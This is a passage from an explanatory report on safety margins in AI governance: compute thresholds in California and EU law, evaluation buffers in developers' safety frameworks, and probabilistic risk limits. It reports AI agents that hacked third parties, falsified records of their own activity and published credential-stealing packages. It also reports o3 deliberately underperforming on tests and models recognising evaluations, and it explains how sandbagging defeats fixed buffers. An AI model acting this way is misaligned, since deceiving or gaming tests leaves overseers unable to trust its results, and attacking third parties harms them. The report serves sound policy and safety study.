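OpenAI disclosed the breach, though California's law did not require it to. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. McCandlish later said that reliance on the compute threshold had left the incident outside regulation. KQED instead pointed to the kinds of incident the law covers.

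SB 53 sets two conditions for a mandatory report. The model must have used more than 10^26 operations, and the event must fit one of four definitions of a critical safety incident. LawAI, a legal research institute, sets out how narrow these are:

- Theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury.
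- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- A model's deception of its developer counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The breach did not kill or injure anyone, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion, so the first three definitions do not apply. The fourth comes closest, because some of the agents falsified records of their own activity. KQED states that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The statute attaches that exclusion to the fourth definition, and it covers evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had to conclude that the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic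 risk. LawAI thinks no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

It is unknown whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the breach. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the internal model had used more or less than 10^26 operations. McCandlish is unlikely to know either, since he said in the same statement that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

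The incident definitions, as the state read them, therefore excluded the breach regardless of the models' training compute. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", an explanation unrelated to compute. A threshold of 10^25 could have made the breach reportable only if the incident definitions had also been broader and the models' training compute fell between the two thresholds.

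The narrow definitions were a political choice. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) wrote that legislators limited the reports on hacking to cases of physical harm during negotiations over the bill.

Events in Europe support the same reading. OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, which uses a compute threshold ten times lower. But the Act's definition of a serious incident has a similar gap. It covers serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, though they do not bind companies or courts. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of another incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials.

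### California's review

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI laws after the breach, and his instructions asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like this one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which the state published on 18 November:

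- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving each to write its own.
- Independent experts would test models during training and development as well as after release.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls this power a kill switch.
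- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Most of these measures depend more on what a model does or what stage it has reached than on how much compute went into it. Testing during training would address the Hugging Face case directly, because the main model involved was never meant for release. OpenAI had asked for a similar change in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for attacks on third parties.

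The compute threshold is reviewed on a separate timetable. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. With a *g* of 2.8, a one-year delay leaves the threshold almost three times too high for its original purpose. The department can only recommend a change, so any delay in the legislature adds to the error.

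LawAI instead proposes keeping the threshold as a test of which companies the law covers, but requiring those companies to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including internal ones and those still in training. A developer that had once crossed 10^26 could then not escape the reporting duty by building an equally dangerous model with less compute. This fits Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter better than the present law does, because compute would determine which companies to watch but not what they must report. The proposal would still miss developers that never crossed the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

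Newsom had raised the underlying objection in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that also used a threshold of 10^26. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which has the same threshold.

### The dispute over 10^25 in federal law

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described the bill's 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026, the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, and that such an effect would be reasonable.

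Algorithmic progress alone does not explain a tenfold cut. Anthropic made its recommendation about nine months after SB 53 was signed. In that time, the equivalent threshold would have fallen by a factor of 2.2 at a *g* of 2.8, and by a factor of 2.8 at a *g* of 4. The proposal makes sense if the original threshold was set too high, or if efficiency is improving much faster than published estimates suggest.

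David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. In October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November he said the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

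The two sides give different figures for the compute used to train frontier models, and both may be right. Some leading models may take 10^27 operations to train while others reach a similar level with less than 10^26. If so, any threshold low enough to cover all the capable models would also cover weaker ones that developers trained less efficiently. A threshold of 10^27 would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026.

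Sacks's argument about cost is strongest if compute is the only test. At $14 million a run, many startups could cross the 10^25 threshold, and more will as chips become cheaper. A revenue test answers much of this objection, because a startup with little revenue would escape the heavier duties however much compute it used. But the test would also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model from those duties. Anthropic's willingness to accept the rule does not refute Sacks, because his complaint is that established companies can afford such rules.

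Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the same draft as too weak. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Critics said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. As with SB 53, a low compute threshold brings more models under a law but doesn't determine what the government can do about them.

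### Treaty proposals from 10^24 to 10^27

Some researchers want an international treaty that would prohibit training above a fixed level of compute. The threshold for a ban has to be more accurate than one that only selects models for further examination, because no later examination would correct its errors. Published proposals for the limit range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The lowest proposed figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposed capping training at 10^27 operations and limiting how fast a system may run.

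The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest. With a *g* of 2.8, algorithmic progress would make up that difference in 6.6 years, so a capability that needs 10^27 operations today would need only 10^24 in 2033. The figures differ partly because they serve different aims. Aguirre wanted to permit models like those of early 2025 and stop development before it went much further, so the cap had to lie above the largest training runs known at the time. The institute wanted a margin against future efficiency gains, so it chose a level that developers had already far exceeded.

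Both numbers, like those in the EU and American laws, were chosen by judging how far above or below existing models the threshold should be. The Air Corps chose its factor of 1.5 in a similar way, but its engineers could also load a wing until it broke. No proposal is based on a comparable measurement of the compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If one existed, careful authors would probably not differ by a factor of a thousand.

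Enforcement also influences the choice of threshold. The institute's draft would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster too small to require registration could hardly break the ban. This calculation starts from a failure mechanism, although the failure is cheating rather than a dangerous model.

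The margin still shrinks as algorithms improve. In the LessWrong discussion of McCandlish's disclosure, backslashN worried that it undermines most plans for an international agreement based on verifying compute. One such plan would let researchers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller clusters. A run of 10^24 operations costs only about $1.4 million at the prices assumed above. The institute's draft therefore restricts research on more efficient algorithms, in addition to restricting training.

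## Buffers in tests for dangerous AI capabilities

A compute threshold can only suggest what a model might be able to do. Many developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, and their safety frameworks set out which results require stronger safeguards. These results need their own margin, called an evaluation buffer, so that developers act while a result is still below the level they consider dangerous. Developers test at intervals, and a model can become dangerous between tests. Testers may also fail to elicit an ability that users later bring out with better prompts or tools. Finally, developers need time to act on an alarming result.

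### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) set a numerical buffer in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first safety framework that a leading developer published. It measured the buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a model trained with it on 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from results such as how well a model predicts text.

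A buffered test under this policy worked as follows:

1. Anthropic defined a dangerous level. A model reached it if access to the model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.
2. It set an alert level below the dangerous one. The company aimed for tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model.
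3. It tested each model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.
4. If a model reached the alert level and the next set of safeguards was ready, training could continue. Otherwise the company would pause training and investigate.

If the investigation showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the dangerous level, Anthropic would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually keep it from having to withdraw a released model.

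The stated reason for the sixfold buffer was that it had to exceed the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could safely continue during the tests. Suppose a model scores just below the alert level on day 15 of a training run. If the run performs the same number of operations every day, the total reaches four times its day-15 level on day 60, when the next test is due. It reaches six times that level on day 90, when the model reaches the dangerous level. The testers have the 30 days between those dates to finish the test and act on it. This explains why the buffer was larger than four, but not why it was six instead of five or ten. The policy gave no reason for the fourfold interval.

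### Why sixfold can be too small

The 30 days in that example are based on the assumption that only the training run improves. But people also find better ways to use a model after its developer has tested it. Suppose these improvements are worth a fivefold increase in compute. The table shows the case of a model that narrowly avoids triggering one test.

| Stage | Effective compute (alert level = 1) |
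|---|---|
| At the last test | Just under 1 |
| Just before the next test | 4 |
| The same model with later improvements | 20 |
| Dangerous level with a sixfold buffer | 6 |

The model could pass the dangerous level by a factor of 3.3 in compute before anyone tests it again. Preventing this requires a buffer of more than twentyfold (4 × 5).

The fivefold figure comes from Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolding and ways of choosing the best of several answers. For each, they estimated how much more training compute would produce the same rise in a benchmark score. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically took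 less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and did not run their own experiments, and a technique that helps greatly with one task may do little for another. A developer also cannot simply multiply the gains, because two techniques may correct the same weakness. The models in the study also predate the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. Two years later, Anthropic still had no good metric for these gains, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) counted them in calendar time.

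The sixfold buffer can be partly defended. Anthropic intended to test every three months with close to the best elicitation techniques it had, so the only elicitation gains the buffer had to cover were those from techniques that appeared after a test. Suppose new techniques add gains at a steady rate of fivefold a year. In three months they add a factor of 5^(1/4), or about 1.5. Multiplying this by the fourfold increase in effective compute allowed between tests gives 6, so the buffer was just large enough, though it left no time to respond. With six months between tests, the gain from new techniques is about 2.2 and the buffer has to be about 9.

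Retesting does not help once someone has stolen a model. A thief can keep applying new techniques to the stolen weights, and at the same assumed rate, two years of new techniques would amount to a factor of 25. The 2025 policy allowed some headroom for theft and for customers who fine-tune a model in the months after a test. Anthropic did not state how much, and said such effects were very difficult to estimate.

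### From a number to a forecast

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. After reviewing its first year under the policy, it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with the techniques it had, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. The company believed the risk from these lapses was minimal, partly because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

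Testing a model with only one attempt per task can greatly understate its ability. The 2023 policy set one of its limits at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to self-replication. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts is well below that limit. But if it has an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt at every task, four attempts per task would let it solve an average of 59% of the tasks at least once. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others would have the same single-attempt score, but wouldn't benefit from more attempts.

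The revised policy replaced the buffer with an argument. For a model notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level unless widely accessible techniques improved surprisingly fast. It also had to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next round. If it could not make this case, it would treat the model as dangerous. The company kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter schedule had led its teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them.

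In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the thresholds, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It rewrote the whole policy later that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months, and no longer sets a compute interval or a numerical buffer. According to Anthropic, this version was still current on 2 December 2026.

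One of Anthropic's thresholds builds in lead time instead. The company considers AI research dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as the probable cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means about 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. Because Anthropic can act on what it expects, it does not have to wait until a model has caused the acceleration. Anthropic adds that it may make sense to create earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would restore something like an alert level.

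Anthropic used the forward-looking part of this definition in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a financial filing in which the company stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and how fast its work was advancing overall, not on the performance of its existing models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the company's future research.

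Replacing the number with a forecast was reasonable, since nobody had measured the sixfold distance, but it makes the margin harder for outsiders to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning with access to unpublished information. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. A model can pass such a threshold and still be safe, which is the buffer's purpose, but the disagreement suggests that even well-informed evaluators could not tell exactly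 where the models stood relative to it.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a path the company has identified. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It promised "early warning" tests with an adequate safety buffer but did not state the buffer's size. The sixfold interval between tests was as large as Anthropic's whole buffer, so with the same fivefold allowance for later improvements, Google DeepMind would need a thirtyfold buffer (6 × 5).

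The early 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defined an alert threshold for each critical level. A model crossed the threshold if it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Under this definition, the size of the buffer should match the progress expected between tests, and it can differ for each danger. The company still has to estimate that progress. The framework also allowed the company to test more often or move the threshold if models improved faster than expected.

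Within months, Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that the model had passed the alert threshold for a critical level of help with cyberattacks, but had not reached that level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. This is how a buffer should work, although the episode does not show how far the model was from the critical level.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. It graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower, as an earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records. A medium grade could therefore act as a warning. OpenAI rated o1-preview medium for biological threats because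 the model could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats.

The 2025 version of the framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In biology, a High model gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A Critical model can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Neither is an alert level set a known amount below a danger, and because they involve different users and tasks, there is no obvious way to express the distance between them as a multiple of compute. OpenAI has also given warnings in words, for example that its deep research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

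The three companies began with testing intervals of twofold, fourfold and sixfold. None derived its interval from measurements of how fast dangerous abilities improve. METR found that nine of the twelve safety frameworks published by December 2025 covered how often to test and seven covered full elicitation.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed measuring the margin between safety levels in terms of risk. Its *Responsible Scaling* tentatively recommends setting one safety level at a hundredth of the risk of the level above. If the upper level corresponds to a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year before safeguards, the lower one corresponds to 1 in a million. This measures the quantity that matters directly, but it requires estimating a very small probability, and engineers find such estimates unreliable even for well-understood materials such as steel.

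### Turning compute into a test score

A buffer measured in compute is useful only if testers can translate it into a score. For example, if a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model becomes dangerous when it completes the task half the time, then each step must succeed about 96.6% of the time. To apply a sixfold buffer, testers would need to know what score a model would get with a sixth of the compute.

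If the failure rate per step halves with every fourfold increase in compute, the smaller model fails 8.3% of the steps and completes the task 18% of the time. If the rate halves with every doubling of compute, the model fails 20% of the steps and completes the task 1% of the time. A sixfold buffer therefore requires an alert level of 18% in the first case and 1% in the second. A company that used 18% in the second case would get its warning much too late.

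Both cases assume that abilities improve smoothly. If an ability appears suddenly, a model may show no sign of it at one test and have it in full by the next, however low the company sets the alert. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Testers can partly guard against this by scoring the individual steps of a task, since models often improve at these before they can complete the whole task, but testers have to know which steps matter.

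The same scale is also used for very different dangers. By 2025 Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mix of data, including coding and science. Suppose a new training method improves coding as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but does nothing for biology. With equal weights and a geometric mean, the overall increase is the square root of 10, or about 3.2 times. That is too small to trigger a test set at a fourfold increase, even though the gain in coding alone exceeds a sixfold buffer. The Eurocode's single factor for wind and snow is a milder version of this problem.

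A separate buffer for each domain would solve the averaging problem, but each domain would need a defined danger threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no threshold for cyberattacks and committed the company only to continued assessment, so no buffer could be set for that domain.

### Test scores and real-world help

Even a well-placed alert protects only against the ability that the test measures. A model that answers written questions about a pathogen may still be little help to someone who lacks practical laboratory skills. Uplift trials come closer to measuring how much a model helps people, by comparing those who have access to it with those who do not. METR reports that Anthropic combined such trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a biology benchmark and a test of how far the model could automate the acquisition of a pathogen.

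A larger buffer can absorb the error if a benchmark understates how much a model helps attackers by a constant factor. It may not be enough if the benchmark omits the step that actually holds attackers back, because the score and the danger can then change independently. Kasirzadeh (2024) also notes in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that attackers can combine several models that are each safe alone. A buffer on each model's score does not cover the combination unless someone tests the models together.

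Tests also stop registering gains in ability once models solve nearly every task, so testers cannot see how much of the buffer remains. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research by August 2026.

The dangerous level is also uncertain. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the self-replication abilities in its first policy would no longer require the stronger safeguards, and made that threshold a checkpoint for further tests. The original level was a placeholder, so correcting it was reasonable. But a company that can raise the dangerous level as its models approach it can keep a nominal buffer without keeping any real distance from danger. NASA officials did something similar when cracked turbine blades led them to redefine what counted as an engine failure.

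### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model tries its best. The 2023 policy warned that a future model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities during tests. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose after it read that a high score would prevent its release. The test scenarios were artificial, so the results do not show how often models do this in ordinary tests.

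A model that recognises a test has an opportunity to underperform on it, though it may not do so. In its own audits of model behaviour, Anthropic found signs in some runs that a model knew it was being evaluated. For its main case studies, the company chose runs in which the model did not mention this, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges, as another limitation of its August 2026 report, that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

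A fixed buffer can correct for weak elicitation if the error stays roughly the same from one model to the next. Suppose tests typically miss half of a model's ability, measured in compute. The company can correct for this by doubling the buffer, from 20 to 40 in the earlier example.

A model that deliberately keeps its score below the alert level breaks this link. If the alert level were 1 and three models with true abilities of 1.5, 6 and 60 each held their scores at 0.9, the tests would understate their abilities by factors of 1.7, 6.7 and 67. The error grows with the model's true ability and can't be detected from the results. Any fixed buffer is therefore too small to catch models above some level of ability.

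### Shrinking the gap

A defender of buffers can reply that companies need a smaller buffer if they test more often and work harder to elicit a model's capabilities. If a company tests after every doubling of effective compute and also every month, a fivefold yearly gain from new techniques adds only a factor of 1.14 between tests. The buffer then has to exceed 2 × 1.14, or about 2.3, so a sixfold buffer would leave a factor of 2.6 for slow responses and imperfect elicitation.

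This is hard to do without lowering the quality of the tests, which fell under Anthropic's three-month schedule. The company's later policy used quick automated tests to decide when a model needed a thorough assessment. If a model was just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready. The permitted increase then depends on how close the model is to the threshold, which is more useful than using the same interval for every model.

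Kasirzadeh argues for larger buffers at higher safety levels, at least until better tests exist. Larger buffers help protect against slow responses and ordinary elicitation errors, but they can also delay development. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, effective compute grows about 12.6-fold a year. A sixfold buffer would then provide a warning about eight and a half months before models reach the dangerous level, and a twentyfold buffer about 14 months before. A company that has to pause at the alert level would lose almost six more months of development with the larger buffer, possibly because it underestimated the level at which models become dangerous.

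More evidence about the model protects against deliberate underperformance better than a wider buffer does. Testers can remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, fine-tune it on the task, compare its results with those of similar models, and look for signs of underperformance in its written reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped the evaluators conclude that it was unlikely to be holding back strategically, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model gave them further confidence in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Reviewing written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

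## Safety margins in decisions to release an AI model

A developer's decision whether to release a model depends on test results, who might misuse the model, how well the safeguards work and how much harm would be acceptable. The final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, appeared in July 2025. Under the Code, developers are expected to build a safety margin into the release decision.

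### The margin in the European code

The requirement for a safety margin is in Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For each systemic risk, a developer that signs the code divides the possible levels of danger into risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though the developer can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Every signatory must cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

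The developer then compares the model with the tiers, adds the safety margin and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that it soon will be, the developer must strengthen the safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again.

The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The table lists the code's examples for each area. The last column, which is not from the code, gives possible units for measuring the error.

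| Area of uncertainty | Examples in the code | Possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | Months of progress, or a multiple of effective compute |
| Assessments of the risk | Tests fail to elicit an ability, or similar assessments have been wrong before | Points on a test |
| Safeguards | Someone circumvents, disables or subverts them | Share of attacks that get through |

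In principle, the code calls for margins suited to each risk. It does not specify their size or unit, and it lets developers estimate the risk itself in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Developers must report details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, but the public may never learn how large a margin a company used. The report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for going ahead would no longer hold.

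### Tiers described in words

A margin is easiest to state when the tier is defined by a number. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, defines a tier for cyberattacks this way. A model reaches it if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

Suppose that the length of task a model can solve doubles every four months, and that tests may understate it by half. METR's example allows up to six months between full assessments of a developer's most capable model. In that time, the task length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.8. Multiplying by 2 to allow for the tests' possible understatement gives 5.7, so the developer should treat a model as having reached the 8-hour tier once it solves tasks of about 1.4 hours (8/5.7) in tests.

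This margin covers the first two rows of the table but not the third. Someone who gets around the safeguards gets whatever ability the model has, and subtracting hours from the tier, however many, does not account for that failure.

Most companies don't define their tiers with numbers. OpenAI's High level in biology, for instance, depends on whether a model's help is "meaningful", and nobody can say what 20% less than meaningful help would be. Tiers like this can be ranked, but the distances between them are unknown, so the only possible margin is a whole tier, where the developer treats the model as if it had already reached the next one. The size of that margin depends on where the company happened to draw the lines between tiers.

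### What companies have put in their frameworks

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from powerful technologies, compared the safety frameworks of leading AI companies with Measure 4.1. It found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their thresholds mostly in words and did not explain in detail how they had chosen them. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. The company kept a list of worrying capabilities that it shared only with selected organisations.

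Meta's framework had three levels. The company would release a model that gave attackers no significant help, withhold one that gave them significant help, and stop developing one that could uniquely enable a catastrophe.

The institute's entries for these companies and for xAI do not mention a safety margin. The companies may still use one, since the details belong in confidential reports to the AI Office, and Meta declined to sign the code.

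xAI was the only company to set numerical limits for misuse and loss of control. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. With limits like these, a company could easily state a margin, for example by acting at 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 20. But the Future of Life Institute points out that xAI tied neither limit to a specific threat. If a model answers 1 restricted question in 20 and the attempts are independent, a user who rephrases a question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A margin below the limit is of little use unless someone has shown that the limit itself is safe.

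Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve frameworks in more detail. They scored each from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others checked the results for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%.

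Companies scored especially low on defining how much risk is tolerable, and the highest score was Meta's 22%. None of the twelve companies stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

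These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company can score badly despite good unpublished practices, or score well despite setting its thresholds too high. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. The exact ranking is therefore less informative than the finding that none of the companies gave a probability.

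Stelling and colleagues also criticise clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic judge their safeguards relative to those of competitors. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor developed a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the existing risk. This reasoning is sound for one company but fails across an industry, because small increases compound. If five companies in turn each add 10% to the existing risk, the total rises by 61%.

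### Stating the acceptable risk as a probability

Other industries often set a limit on the probability of a defined harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give several examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two such limits and require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

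A developer could adopt a similar limit for AI. Suppose a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The developer makes three estimates:

- There is a 20% chance each year that a capable group attempts such an attack.
- The model's help would raise the group's chance of success by 2 percentage points.
- The safeguards would fail to stop 1 in 100 such groups from getting that help.

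The added risk is 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 4 in 100,000 a year, which is below the limit by a factor of 2.5.

Suppose each of the three estimates could be too low by a factor of 3. If all of them are, the risk is 27 times higher, about 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent and lognormal, a combined error by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, is as unlikely as a threefold error in one estimate. The margin of 2.5 is too small in both cases. Assuming independence may also be too optimistic, because a group skilled enough to attempt the attack is probably better than most at getting past safeguards.

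This method is appealing because it treats every error, including a failure of the safeguards, as a multiplier on the same quantity. Koessler and colleagues add that a company could use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons and so spend its safety budget more consistently. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable after seeing the estimate.

The numbers are hard to find because there have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend largely on risk models and expert judgment. Companies know what their AI models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers. A company under commercial pressure can also choose figures that understate the risk. Dividing each estimate in the example by 2.2 would make the risk look ten times smaller, and outsiders would struggle to prove any of the new figures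 wrong.

People also disagree about what the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing rules in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts about such thresholds in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty, that reliable methods for estimating the risks were lacking, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. Determining which risks to accept was still among the topics of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

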